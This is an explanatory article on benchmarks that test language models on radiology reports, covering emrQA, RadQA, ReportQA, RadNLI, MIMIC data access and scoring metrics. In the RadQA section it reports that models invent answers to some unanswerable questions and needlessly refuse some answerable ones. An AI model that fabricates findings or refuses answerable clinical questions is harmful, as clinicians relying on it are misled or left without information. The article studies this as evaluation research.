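# Evaluating general-purpose language models on questions about radiology reports

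## Radiology reports and the tests built from them

A radiology report is a doctor's written interpretation of a medical scan, such as an X-ray or a CT scan. Language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, can answer questions about these reports, and researchers have built tests, called benchmarks, to measure how well they do it. A benchmark pairs each question with a gold label, the answer it treats as correct. Readers often take a high score as evidence that a model is ready for clinical work. The strength of that evidence depends on the reports, the questions, the gold labels and some simple arithmetic.

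Until recently, according to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), anyone who wanted to turn radiology reports into labels had to train a language model separately for each use. A large general-purpose model, though not built specifically for radiology, can do this from written instructions, which is why hospitals care how well it reads reports.

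### What a report contains

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, writes the report for the clinician who ordered the scan. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, reserves interpretation for physicians, excluding nurses and the technologists who operate the scanners. Patients increasingly read reports too. US law now requires the immediate release of medical records to patients, and British patients can open their reports in a phone app. However, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* notes that most reports are still written well above average literacy levels.

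Chest X-ray reports typically have four sections: indication, comparison, findings and impression. The indication gives the reason for the scan. It draws on the referral, the ordering clinician's message to the radiologist describing the patient's condition and what the clinician wants to know. The comparison names any earlier scan the radiologist looked at. The findings describe the image in detail, and the impression summarises them, largely with the referral in mind. Here is an invented example.

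> INDICATION: 71-year-old woman with cough and fever. Evaluate for pneumonia.
>
> COMPARISON: Chest X-ray from three days earlier.
>
> FINDINGS: The heart remains mildly enlarged. A patchy opacity at the left lung base has increased and may represent pneumonia or atelectasis. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.
>
> IMPRESSION: Increasing left basal opacity, possibly pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion.

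An opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should. Atelectasis is the partial collapse of a lung, a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The impression omits the heart and pneumothorax, so a model given only the impression cannot answer a question about either.

### Why the language is hard to label

Radiology reports use a narrower vocabulary than other clinical notes, but they can still be hard to label because radiologists often hedge. In the example, "may represent" leaves open whether the woman has pneumonia. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which annotators had marked 14,049 findings, about 15% of them hedged. The most common hedging word was "or", ahead of "likely" and "may". Hedging was especially common for pneumonia.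 Of 439 mentions, radiologists hedged 214, denied pneumonia in 193 and affirmed it in only 32. A benchmark that labels every mention yes or no would have to impose an answer on the nearly half of these mentions that radiologists left uncertain.

Reports also name many conditions that the patient does not have, because radiologists are expected to rule them out in writing. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) tells radiologists to answer the referral's question explicitly, for instance by writing that there is no evidence of pneumothorax. In the reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, 854 of the 908 mentions of pneumothorax stated outright that there was none. A program that took every mention as a sign of the condition would be wrong about nearly all of them.

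A report that compares a scan with an earlier one describes the patient at two times. "The heart remains mildly enlarged" means that the heart is mildly enlarged now and was at the earlier scan. "Stable" means that nothing has changed, so an enlarged heart described as stable is still enlarged. The labeller usually has only the current report, so if the radiologist had written just "heart size unchanged", the labeller could not tell from that sentence whether the heart was enlarged.

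The invented report does not mention the ribs. A clinician would probably conclude that they looked normal, since a radiologist who noticed a fracture would normally mention it, but the text does not establish this. Radiologists also leave out steps in their reasoning, and may write "congestive heart failure" without listing the enlarged heart that usually goes with it. When Rabaey and colleagues filled in such steps using rules that medical experts had agreed on, they added 4,761 findings, increasing the annotators' total by a third. These additions are inferred from what usually accompanies a diagnosis, so they may be wrong for a particular patient.

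In *CLEAR*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with chest X-ray labels that offered four choices: positive, negative, uncertain and unmentioned. Their radiologist found the line between "negative" and "unmentioned" vague. They eventually relabelled reports on a five-step scale from "confidently absent" to "confidently present", then merged the steps into positive, negative and unclear.

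### The formats of the tests

A benchmark writer can put the same report to a model in several ways.

| Format | Item on the invented report | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive question | Is there fluid around the lung? | "small left pleural effusion" |
| Extractive question without an answer | Is there a rib fracture? | Unanswerable |
| Yes/no question | Is there a pneumothorax? | No |
| Multiple-choice question | How has the left basal opacity changed: improving, stable, worsening or mixed? | Worsening |
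| Free-text question | What might explain the fever? | Possibly pneumonia, though the opacity may be atelectasis |
| Entailment | Premise: "There is a small left pleural effusion." Hypothesis: "There is a pleural effusion." | Entailment |

In extractive question answering, the model must answer by marking a span of the report's own words. RadQA, the best-known dataset of this kind for radiology, also includes questions that the report does not answer, and the correct response to these is that there is no answer. The format keeps the model close to the text, but people can disagree about where a span should begin and end. For example, many readers would also accept "pleural effusion" as the answer in the first row of the table.

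Yes/no and multiple-choice questions are easy to mark because an answer either matches the gold label or does not. However, random guessing gets, on average, half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right and a quarter of four-option questions. The format can also hide uncertainty in a report. In the invented report, "Does the patient have pneumonia?" has no correct yes/no answer, so the question writer must add a third option or drop the question. Free-text questions leave room for uncertainty, but then a person or program has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

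The entailment task, also called natural language inference, gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, instead of a question. The model decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). Swapping the table's two sentences changes the label to neutral, because a pleural effusion need not be small or on the left. RadNLI is the standard test of this type for radiology. Some researchers simplify the task to two labels, entailed or not, and use it to check the sentences of machine-written reports against a radiologist's report.

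People often quote scores from two other kinds of test alongside these. Visual question answering gives the model the scan itself. *Visual Question Answering evaluation dataset for MIMIC CXR* (Kohlberger, Lau and colleagues, 2025) provides one such set for chest X-rays. A model can fail there because it does not detect the effusion in the image, whereas in report question answering a radiologist has already written it down. Board-examination questions, which are taken from or modelled on the exams doctors sit to qualify in a specialty, mostly test medical knowledge, such as which disease typically produces a given pattern or what to do next. A model may know the causes of pleural effusion thoroughly and still miss the "no" in "no pleural effusion". The skills overlap, since a reader needs some medical knowledge to recognise "opacity" as a possible answer to a question about infiltrates, but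 a score on one kind of test is weak evidence about performance on another.

### The MIMIC collections

Hospitals rarely publish their reports. *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found that only 14 of 164 studies had made their data available. Most public tests therefore draw on one source, the MIMIC collections of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients and supplied the reports for RadQA. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) contains 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 studies and a report for each study. RadNLI, the CLEAR test set and the reports that Rabaey and colleagues analysed all come from it. The largest collection of text is *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), with 2.3 million radiology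 reports on all kinds of scan.

According to MIMIC's documentation for the chest X-ray set, practising radiologists wrote these reports during routine care, so the language is real. But it comes from one American hospital, so benchmarks built from the reports may agree with one another simply because they share that hospital's phrasing.

The curators de-identified the collections by removing names and other details that could point to a patient. In the chest X-ray reports, they replaced each such detail with three underscores and moved each patient's dates into the 22nd century, keeping their order. Because removal is never perfect, PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes the collections, limits access to researchers who apply with a reference, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. This "credentialed access" is free. Signatories promise not to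 try to identify anyone and not to share their access, a promise that also bears on whether they may send reports to an outside company's model. A June 2026 notice in PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned applicants of significant delays in approval.

### Models and prompts

That promise is one reason to distinguish closed models from open-weight models. Users can reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, only through its maker's service, so the text they submit normally leaves the hospital. The maker of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A hospital with suitable hardware can download them and run the model on its own machines.

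Either kind takes its instructions from a prompt, the text that the user submits. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving solved examples. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) used a typical one for the entailment task. The prompt described GPT-4o as an expert in radiology, listed the three permitted labels, supplied the two sentences and requested only a label. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples. *MAIRA-2* (2024) used one for its two-label entailment check. One of its examples paired a sentence about persistent consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) at the base of the left lung with the plainer statement that consolidation is present there, and gave the label "entailment".

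Including a few examples in the prompt can change a model's score considerably, so a published score applies to a model with a particular prompt. Jiang and colleagues had models label 13 conditions in 100 reports and measured how well they recognised that a condition was absent. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the average F1 across the conditions from 0.63 to 0.74 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only from 0.48 to 0.51 for GPT-4o. The examples made little difference to how well either model recognised conditions that were present.

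Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Asked whether the invented report confirms pneumonia, a model might first note the phrase "may represent", then the alternative diagnosis, and then answer no. Many recent models write out their reasoning without being told to, so testers must record whether this built-in reasoning was on to compare models fairly.

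### Counting right and wrong answers

Medical readers usually want more than the percentage of correct answers, because missing a finding that a report affirms has different consequences from claiming one that it denies. Suppose a model reads 1,000 reports and answers whether the radiologist reports a pneumothorax in each, and that 50 reports affirm one and 950 deny it. The 5% rate is realistic, since Rabaey and colleagues found 43 affirmations among 897 unhedged mentions. The counts below are invented.

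| | Report affirms pneumothorax | Report denies it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Model answers no | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that are truly positive, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model identifies, 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it identifies, 912 of 950, or 96%. Positive predictive value is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, 45 of 83, or 54%. A doctor who acted on every yes would be wrong almost half the time, even though the model answered correctly for 957 of the 1,000 reports, 7 more than a program that always answered no.

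Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of cheap agreement. It compares the observed agreement between two labellers, *p*ₒ, with the agreement to expect by chance, *p*ₑ, if each kept their own proportions of yes and no but handed out the answers at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa can be calculated by treating the gold labels as one labeller and the model as the other. They agree on 95.7% of reports. By chance, both would answer yes on 0.05 × 0.083, or 0.4%, of reports and no on 0.95 × 0.917, or 87.1%, for a total of 87.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.957 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875), or about 0.66. It is exactly zero for the program that always answers no.

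Benchmark builders use kappa mainly to check whether their human labellers agree with one another. Fleiss' kappa is a variant for more than two labellers. When Rabaey and colleagues asked six doctors which of two hedging phrases expressed more certainty, Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, conventionally considered substantial agreement, but the doctors did not always rank the phrases in the same order.

Positive predictive value, kappa and the share of correct answers can change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. If the same model, with its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 96%, is tested on 1,000 reports of which half affirm a pneumothorax, it answers yes correctly 450 times and wrongly 20 times. Its positive predictive value rises from 54% to 96% and its kappa from 0.66 to 0.86, while the share of correct answers falls from 95.7% to 93%. Test builders frequently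 change prevalence, often for good reasons. Jiang and colleagues, for example, left normal studies out of their 100 reports. To know how far to trust a model's yes, a hospital has to recalculate the positive predictive value with its own prevalence.

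## Writing questions about a report

The builders of a report question-answering test must decide who writes the questions, what the writer may look at while writing, and what to do when a report doesn't contain the answer. These choices differ across the datasets emrQA (2018), RadQA (2022) and ReportQA (2026), so a score on one means something different from a score on another.

### Filling in templates: emrQA

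Expert time is the main expense in writing questions. In *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering*, Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues (2018) had eleven medical students write questions about the records of 71 patients. The students wrote 5,696 questions but answered only 1,747 of them.

For *emrQA*, Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) wanted to produce far more questions with about the same effort. They combined the students' questions with 976 that physicians at the US Veterans Administration often wanted answered and 15 from an older study. A program replaced the medical terms with placeholders, so "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of MEDICATION?" Experts corrected the results, leaving 680 templates.

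The team filled the templates from existing annotations, so nobody had to read the notes again. Researchers had already marked drugs, doses, diagnoses and the links between them in hospital notes for a series of competitions called i2b2. Where an annotator had linked nitroglycerin to a dose of 40 mg, the program put nitroglycerin into the dosage template and took the whole line of the note as the answer.

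Each template produces a question for every drug that an annotator marked, in every note, and on average seven templates reword the same question. A note with 20 marked drugs and seven templates for asking about a dose therefore yields 140 questions about doses. Pampari and colleagues reached 455,837 question-answer pairs this way. Soni, Gudala and colleagues (2022), in *RadQA*, counted 73,111 questions after keeping only those with a definite span as the answer. These come from only 303 notes, so there are still about 241 questions per note and more than 100 per template.

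Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, trained a question-answering program on random portions of emrQA's two largest parts. For questions about medication, training on 20% of the questions gave roughly the same performance as training on all of them. For questions about relations, such as which treatment a patient received for which problem, 5% was enough. The medication questions come from 80 templates and the relation questions from 139, so most of the training set repeated what the program had already seen. The experiment concerned training, but repetition also weakens a test, because a model that misreads one template will fail hundreds of items for the same reason, and those failures are not independent evidence.

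Yue and colleagues also read a sample of 50 items from each part. In 96% of the medication items and all of the relation items, the answer contained the key phrase of the question. A program can do well on such items by finding the line that mentions the drug. The answers were often poor as well. Many of the medication notes break sentences across lines, and since emrQA takes whole lines, some gold labels start or stop in the middle of a sentence. Medical experts marked their own answers to the sampled medication questions, and these matched emrQA's with a token F1 (a score for word overlap) of only 74.7 out of 100. The best program scored about 70, so it could gain almost nothing more except by learning the errors in the labels.

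The last experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that a high emrQA score shows a program can understand clinical notes. Medical experts wrote new questions about notes from MIMIC-III, and the performance of the best program trained on emrQA fell by 40% on these questions.

### Working from the referral: RadQA

emrQA's notes are mostly discharge summaries. Soni and colleagues built RadQA for radiology reports, and they went back to writing every question by hand.

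The 1,009 reports are all the radiology reports on 100 patients drawn at random from MIMIC-III, excluding outliers with more than 36 reports. About 60% describe X-rays and 14% CT scans, close to the mix in the whole collection.

Two physicians then wrote questions independently, seeing only the referral for each report. Soni and colleagues told them to write at least one question for each reason for referral, to keep separate reasons in separate questions, and to vary the wording. The physicians could ask about anything the referral named or implied. After removing exact duplicates, the team had 3,074 questions.

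The report was hidden to avoid a bias that affects most tests of this kind. A writer who has just read "bilateral pleural effusions" tends to ask about pleural effusions, in those words, rather than about something the radiologist left out. Suggesting questions to writers causes a similar problem. Annotators for CliniQG4QA, a smaller clinical dataset, could write new questions or pick machine-written ones, and more than 75% of the final questions were machine-written, according to Soni and colleagues.

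The two physicians saw the whole report when answering the questions. Each marked the shortest span that would answer the question by itself, at most one in the findings and one in the impression, or marked the question unanswerable. They met regularly to settle disagreements. For test questions that both physicians answered, the team kept both physicians' spans.

Because of the shortest-span rule, an answer that a clinician would probably accept can be treated as wrong. Nahian and Kavuluru (2024), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, print a RadQA question about an ultrasound of the kidneys. It asks whether there are stones in the kidneys, ureters or bladder, and the gold answer is "Without evidence of hydroephrosis or renal calculi" (the misspelling is in the report; calculi are stones). When Nahian and Kavuluru built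 training data from RadQA, they used the longer sentence, beginning "Both kidneys are normal in appearance", as an example of a wrong answer. The question is also flawed, because it asks about three organs and the gold answer covers only the kidneys. The radiologist described the bladder as normal and did not mention the ureters.

Each question has one label for the findings and one for the impression, so 3,074 questions make 6,148 question-answer pairs. The label is "unanswerable" in 1,754 of these pairs (29%). This is not the share of questions with no answer in the report, because one section can answer a question that the other does not. *RadQA* (Soni and Roberts, 2022), the dataset's download page, gives an example in which the findings answer a question about the size of the heart and the impression does not. Someone who gives a model the whole report must merge the two labels first.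 Otherwise, a correct answer taken from the findings will count as an error when the impression is labeled "unanswerable".

To see what the questions demand, Soni and colleagues examined 100 of the answerable ones. These categories overlap.

| What the question requires | Share of 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Medical or general knowledge to link question and answer | 73% |
| Matching a question to a sentence with a different structure | 66% |
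| Recognising a synonym | 37% |
| Understanding a diagnosis | 26% |
| Finding an answer that is a denial | 23% |
| Knowledge of anatomy | 21% |
| Understanding change since an earlier scan | 18% |

One physician asked whether a gastric cancer had spread to the chest. The answer is in sentences about there being no lung nodules or damaged bone. These contain none of the question's main words, so finding the answer takes medical knowledge. Pampari and colleagues estimated that 39% of the questions in emrQA need such knowledge. Yue and colleagues doubted that the share was even that high, because missing knowledge could explain only 2% of the 100 errors they examined that a program made on emrQA.

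In 2022 the best model on RadQA reached a token F1 of 63.55, while the two physicians averaged 84.52. To build it, Soni and colleagues took a small language model trained on MIMIC notes and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on general questions about Wikipedia articles and then on RadQA. Using emrQA instead of the Wikipedia questions helped less, and a model fine-tuned only on emrQA marked practically every RadQA question unanswerable. So for this task, questions that people had written about unrelated subjects were better preparation than emrQA's template questions about patients.

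*RadQA-DPO* (Nahian and Kavuluru, 2025) improved on earlier systems by 12 to 15 points, with a best score of 77.5. More than 10 of those points came from switching to models that write out their answers; the 2022 models could only mark the start and end of a span of text. Further training on pairs of right and wrong answers added 1 to 3 points. General-purpose models have not matched this fine-tuned model. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 of them on the RadQA test questions, the newest being Claude Opus 5 from July 2026. With no solved examples in the prompt, they scored from 58.8 to 74.8, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest. Adding examples did not bring any of them up to the fine-tuned model's score, even though the scoring slightly favored them.

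### Questions the report does not answer

A test needs unanswerable questions to show whether a model invents an answer when the report doesn't contain one. RadQA's unanswerable questions arose unintentionally, so they reasonably resemble the questions a clinician asks about something the radiologist did not address.

Of the 614 question-answer pairs in Sinha and McDonald's test set, 154 were unanswerable. The 13 models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of these anyway, and declined to answer between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable questions. An invented answer gives the clinician a statement that the radiologist never made, while a needless refusal sends the clinician back to the report.

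Models with similar overall F1 can differ widely in how often they answer unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7 and Llama 4 Maverick 71.0, but Sonnet gave false answers to 11.7% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick to 22.7%. Maverick's F1 was nearly as high because it refused fewer answerable questions. The standard scoring also gives full marks for a correct refusal, so a program that refused every question would score 25 on this test set.

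Sinha and McDonald added one solved example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already contained two answerable ones. The question was about gallbladder stones, and the report described a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed, so it came close to answering the question without doing so. Across 13 models, the example led to 55 fewer false answers on balance, 34 of them from Llama 4 Scout. It also led the models to withdraw 272 answers to answerable questions, and about three quarters of those answers had been at least half right by word overlap. The models became more reluctant to answer in general, without becoming much better at telling which questions to refuse. This was one example in one prompt, and another might work better, but a tester should not assume that adding such an example does no harm.

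Later users of a dataset can also remove its unanswerable questions. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, dropped RadQA's unanswerable pairs and kept 3,509 others to study how open-weight models handle long patient records. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a score on the remaining pairs doesn't measure whether a model invents answers. A reader who sees only "RadQA" in a results table would not know that the unanswerable pairs were missing.

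### Keeping patients apart

Benchmark builders usually divide their items into a training set, a development set for trying out settings, and a test set that they use only at the end. They have to keep all of a patient's reports in the same set, because those reports tend to mention the same findings and devices, such as an enlarged heart or a catheter, often in the same sentences. RadQA has ten reports per patient on average. If builders split the reports at random, a model could be trained on one report and tested on a nearly identical one from the same patient, and so score well partly through memorization.

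Soni and colleagues split the data by patient in the ratio 8:1:1, which leaves only about ten patients for testing. Nahian and Kavuluru count 894 test questions, but they count 280 questions twice because the file contains both physicians' answers to them. Sinha and McDonald count each question once and get 614.

The split still matters for a general-purpose model that has never been trained on the dataset. Solved examples in the prompt should come from patients outside the test set, as in Sinha and McDonald's experiment, which drew them from the training set. A tester who tries ten prompts should choose between them on the development patients; otherwise the test score will be the best of ten attempts. No split helps if the reports themselves were in the model's training data.

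### Questions that grade a report: ReportQA

RadQA evaluates models that answer questions about a given report, whereas *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the report itself. Shi, Yang and colleagues write questions that can be answered from a radiologist's report on a scan, then have a fixed language model, the judge, answer them from a machine-written report on the same scan. The more answers the judge gets right, the more of the radiologist's information the machine-written report has preserved. The score measures how useful a generated report is to someone who cannot see the scan.

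At the start, radiologists helped draw up two knowledge trees for each kind of scan. One tree arranges findings and diagnoses from general to specific, for example placing diffuse brain atrophy below brain atrophy. The other lists fifteen attributes a finding can have, including presence, location, severity and certainty. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then read the reports and sorted what it found into the trees. After one round of additions to the trees for items that did not fit, the pipeline discarded any that still did not fit.

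Templates turned this structured version into multiple-choice questions, one for each pairing of a finding with an attribute. Some additional questions cover the more general finding, so that a report mentioning only "brain atrophy" gets partial credit, and others cover findings the radiologist did not report. Many questions include "Insufficient information" as an option to discourage guessing.

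Shi and colleagues filtered the questions in two stages using the model Qwen3.5-27B. They first had it answer the questions without the report and removed those it got right. They then had it answer the rest with the radiologist's report and removed those it tended to get wrong. This left about 660,000 questions for 6,857 reports, nearly 100 per report.

The first stage would be useful in any test based on reports, because a question that a model can answer without the report either tests background knowledge or has a giveaway in its wording. The second stage removes questions with faulty gold labels, but it also removes sound questions that are too hard for Qwen3.5-27B, which later serves as the judge. Because of this filter, Qwen3.5-27B scores almost perfectly when it reads the radiologists' own reports. The questions would therefore do little to separate strong models in a test of how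 well models read reports.

The final score, QAScore, combines two parts for each report. *P* is the share of questions about the radiologist's positive findings that the judge answers correctly, and if the judge misses that a finding is present, every other question about that finding also counts as wrong. *N* falls as the generated report leads the judge to affirm findings that the radiologist did not report:

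*N* = exp(−λ × share of absent findings wrongly affirmed)

QAScore = 2*PN* / (*P* + *N*)

The constant λ sets how much invented findings affect the score. If *P* is 0.6 and *N* is 0.9, the score is 0.72. A report that mentions no findings invents none, so *N* is 1, but *P* and the score are zero.

Shi and colleagues tested how well QAScore agrees with radiologists on 100 machine-written chest X-ray reports in which two radiologists had counted the errors. The correlation between QAScore and the number of errors had a magnitude of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was the highest of the nine measures they compared, but an earlier measure called GREEN reached 0.42. With only 100 reports, the margin of error on QAScore's correlation runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.59, so QAScore's lead over GREEN is uncertain. A correlation of 0.45 also means that QAScore accounts for only about a fifth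 of the variation in radiologists' error counts (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The test covered only chest X-rays, whereas more than three quarters of ReportQA's questions concern CT scans.

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to write questions from reports, but it tested models on the X-rays without showing them the reports. GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points, then used those to write about 696,000 four-option questions. The best model, Google's MedGemma, answered 83% correctly, which measures how well it reads images rather than reports.

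The early faults in ReXVQA came from how the questions were written. When experts reviewed 120 questions, 10.8% had more than one valid answer, mostly questions about what was absent. For example, "Which of these is not present?" has more than one valid answer if at least two of the options are missing from the scan. Another 6.7% referred needlessly to an earlier scan, and 3.3% mentioned findings that were not in the report. Pal and colleagues revised their instructions to GPT-4o and added checks against the reports, after which a study of 300 questions found two errors.

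### Realism, scale, cost and bias

| | emrQA | RadQA | ReportQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 303 hospital notes | 1,009 radiology reports | 6,857 radiology reports |
| Questions | 73,111 | 3,074 | About 660,000 |
| Source of the wording | Templates from physicians' real questions | Two physicians reading the referral | Templates over radiologists' knowledge trees |
| Source of the gold labels | Annotations from earlier competitions | The same two physicians | A language model |
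| Expert labour | Checking 680 templates | Writing and answering every question | Designing the trees |
| Unanswerable questions | None | 1,754 of 6,148 pairs | An "Insufficient information" option |
| Main bias | Question and answer share words | Covers only what the referral raises | Favours what one model can answer |

RadQA is the most realistic of the three as a test of reading reports, but the physicians who wrote its questions had not ordered the scans and had seen only the referrals. They could not ask about unexpected findings in a report, as clinicians often want to do after reading one. emrQA started from things physicians wanted to know, but it lost most of the benefit by turning their questions into templates and using whole lines as answers.

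A language model can write 100 questions about a report, whereas RadQA's physicians wrote about three per report. But the extra questions tend to cover the same facts, so asking a model 100 questions about one report reveals less about it than asking one question about each of 100 reports. For a hospital testing a model on its own reports, a few hundred questions that clinicians wrote from referrals would probably be more useful than thousands from a template. Templates are better for checking a fixed list of findings, where the questions never need to change.

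The wording of a question is itself a source of bias. Shi and colleagues asked models to write a report without giving them an image, and the models denied most findings. When the same models answered separate questions, still without an image, they leaned mildly towards saying that the finding was present. Shi and colleagues think the training data and the wording both contribute, since a question about a lesion suggests that there is one. They tested models that interpret images, but a model that reads reports can pick up the same hint.

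### One referral, several questions

An example from Soni and colleagues illustrates these problems. A 64-year-old man with a recent heart attack has increasing swelling and shortness of breath, and the clinician orders a chest X-ray to look for congestive heart failure (CHF) and effusions.

The radiologist reports an enlarged heart, "stable in the interval", hazy opacities in both lungs "consistent with acute CHF", fluid around both lungs, and barium left in the colon from another test. The impression repeats the findings of fluid in and around the lungs but does not mention the size of the heart. The first two questions below are from RadQA, and the others are invented.

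| Question | Answer in the findings | Answer in the impression | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any sign of pleural effusion? | "bilateral pleural effusions" | "Bilateral pleural effusions" | Good |
| Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge? | "enlarged in size" | Unanswerable | Ambiguous |
| Is the heart larger than on the earlier X-ray? | "stable in the interval" | Unanswerable | Good |
| How much has the heart grown since the earlier X-ray? | None that fits | Unanswerable | Leading |
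| On which side is the effusion? | "bilateral" | "Bilateral" | Leading |
| Is the fluid in the lungs worse than before? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Good, and hard |
| How well do the heart valves close? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Good, but easy |

The question about pleural effusion comes straight from the referral, has a short answer, and does not hint at the answer. The question about the cardiac silhouette, the heart's outline on the X-ray, is ambiguous. "Did it enlarge?" can mean "Is it enlarged?", to which the answer is yes, or "Has it grown?", to which the answer is no. The gold label fits the first reading, so a model that answered "stable in the interval" would score zero for a defensible answer. Asking one of the two questions plainly would fix this.

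A leading question can assume something false or something true. "How much has the heart grown?" falsely assumes that the heart has grown, and a model that accepts this will invent a change. "On which side is the effusion?" correctly assumes that there is one, so a model could get the point without having noticed the effusion. Splitting this question into "Is there an effusion?" and "If so, on which side?" solves the problem, provided that the second answer counts only when the first is right. QAScore treats attributes this way.

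The unanswerable question about the valves is easy to refuse because nothing in the report is close to it. The one about fluid in the lungs is a better test. The clinician would want to know the answer, the radiologist did compare the X-ray with an earlier one, and a model could wrongly answer with the phrase "stable in the interval", which describes the heart.

"Is there barium in the left colon?" would have a clear answer, but it repeats the report almost word for word, and nobody working from the referral would ask it. "Does the patient have CHF?" is a natural question, but it needs a span or free-text answer because a yes/no label would lose the uncertainty in the report's phrase "consistent with".

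"Is there a pneumothorax?" is the hardest question to label because the radiologist did not mention one, which leaves the same doubt as the unmentioned ribs in the earlier invented report. Two careful physicians could label it differently, so the test's builders need to write a rule for unmentioned findings before anyone starts marking answers.

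## Building sentence pairs that test inference

A model can find the right sentence in a report and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Entailment tests measure inference separately from search, because the model gets only a premise and a hypothesis instead of a full report.

Judging a sentence pair takes medical vocabulary and some ordinary logic. *Compositional Zero-Shot Domain Transfer with Text-to-Text Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "There are no bony abnormalities" and "There are osseous abnormalities". To see the contradiction, the reader has to know that "osseous" means "bony" and that "no" reverses a claim. The task assumes that both sentences describe the same patient at the same time. Otherwise "the heart is enlarged" and "the heart is normal" could both be true.

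### How Miura and colleagues built RadNLI

In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020), Miura, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to write chest X-ray reports and wanted a second program to check its sentences against a radiologist's. They built RadNLI to test the second program.

The test sentences come from the validation part of MIMIC-CXR, and the checker's training pairs come from the separate training part. Radiologists wrote the test sentences for their own reports, not as test questions.

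Two randomly drawn sentences are usually unrelated, so the correct label for most random pairs is "neutral", and a model could do well by always giving that answer. The team therefore kept only pairs with a BERTScore of at least 0.5. BERTScore estimates how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's numerical representations of their words. The filter makes the neutral pairs harder because their sentences resemble each other. It may also exclude pairs in which one sentence follows from the other but uses very different words, and these pairs often require the most medical knowledge.

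The team also wanted equal numbers of the three labels, so they chose pairs using a model's predictions, based on an older set of clinical sentence pairs called MedNLI. Such predictions are rough, as a model the team trained on MedNLI got only 53.3% of RadNLI's test items right. The gold labels that people assigned later may not be balanced, so a tester should count them before calculating the score expected from guessing.

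This process produced 480 pairs. One medical expert and one computer scientist labelled each pair in both directions, swapping premise and hypothesis, which gave 960 items. Swapping exposes a model that only measures resemblance, because resemblance is the same in both directions and entailment often is not. Contradiction is also the same in both directions, because if the truth of one sentence makes the other false, the reverse also holds. Swapping a contradictory pair therefore doesn't test a model further, but it helps test builders find labelling errors, since a pair labelled "contradiction" in one direction and anything else in the other must contain one.

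The medical expert could recognise synonyms, and the computer scientist was probably more used to strict definitions. When they disagreed, they settled the label by discussing it with another computer scientist. No second doctor was involved to catch medical mistakes. Miura and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed, which would have shown how hard the labelling was.

Finally, the team split the 960 items into a validation set and a test set of 480 each, with no hand-labelled training set. The published examples list the two directions of a pair one after the other, so the 480 test items probably come from about 240 different pairs. They therefore carry less information than 480 unrelated items would.

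### The pneumothorax pair

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *RadNLI*, the dataset's download page, print a few examples, including these three.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| The heart size is normal. | Pulmonary vascularity is normal. | Neutral |
| Previously seen pneumothorax is no longer visualized. | No pleural effusions or pneumothorax. | Neutral |
| No pleural effusions or pneumothorax. | Previously seen pneumothorax is no longer visualized. | Entailment |

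The first label is correct because a patient can have a normal heart and abnormal blood vessels in the lungs. The second is also correct because the premise covers the pneumothorax but does not establish whether there is fluid around the lungs.

The third label is doubtful. The hypothesis implies that no pneumothorax is visible now, which follows from the premise. It also presupposes that an earlier scan showed one, which the premise does not support. Radiologists routinely write "no pneumothorax" about patients who have never had one. On a strict reading, the label should be neutral in both directions.

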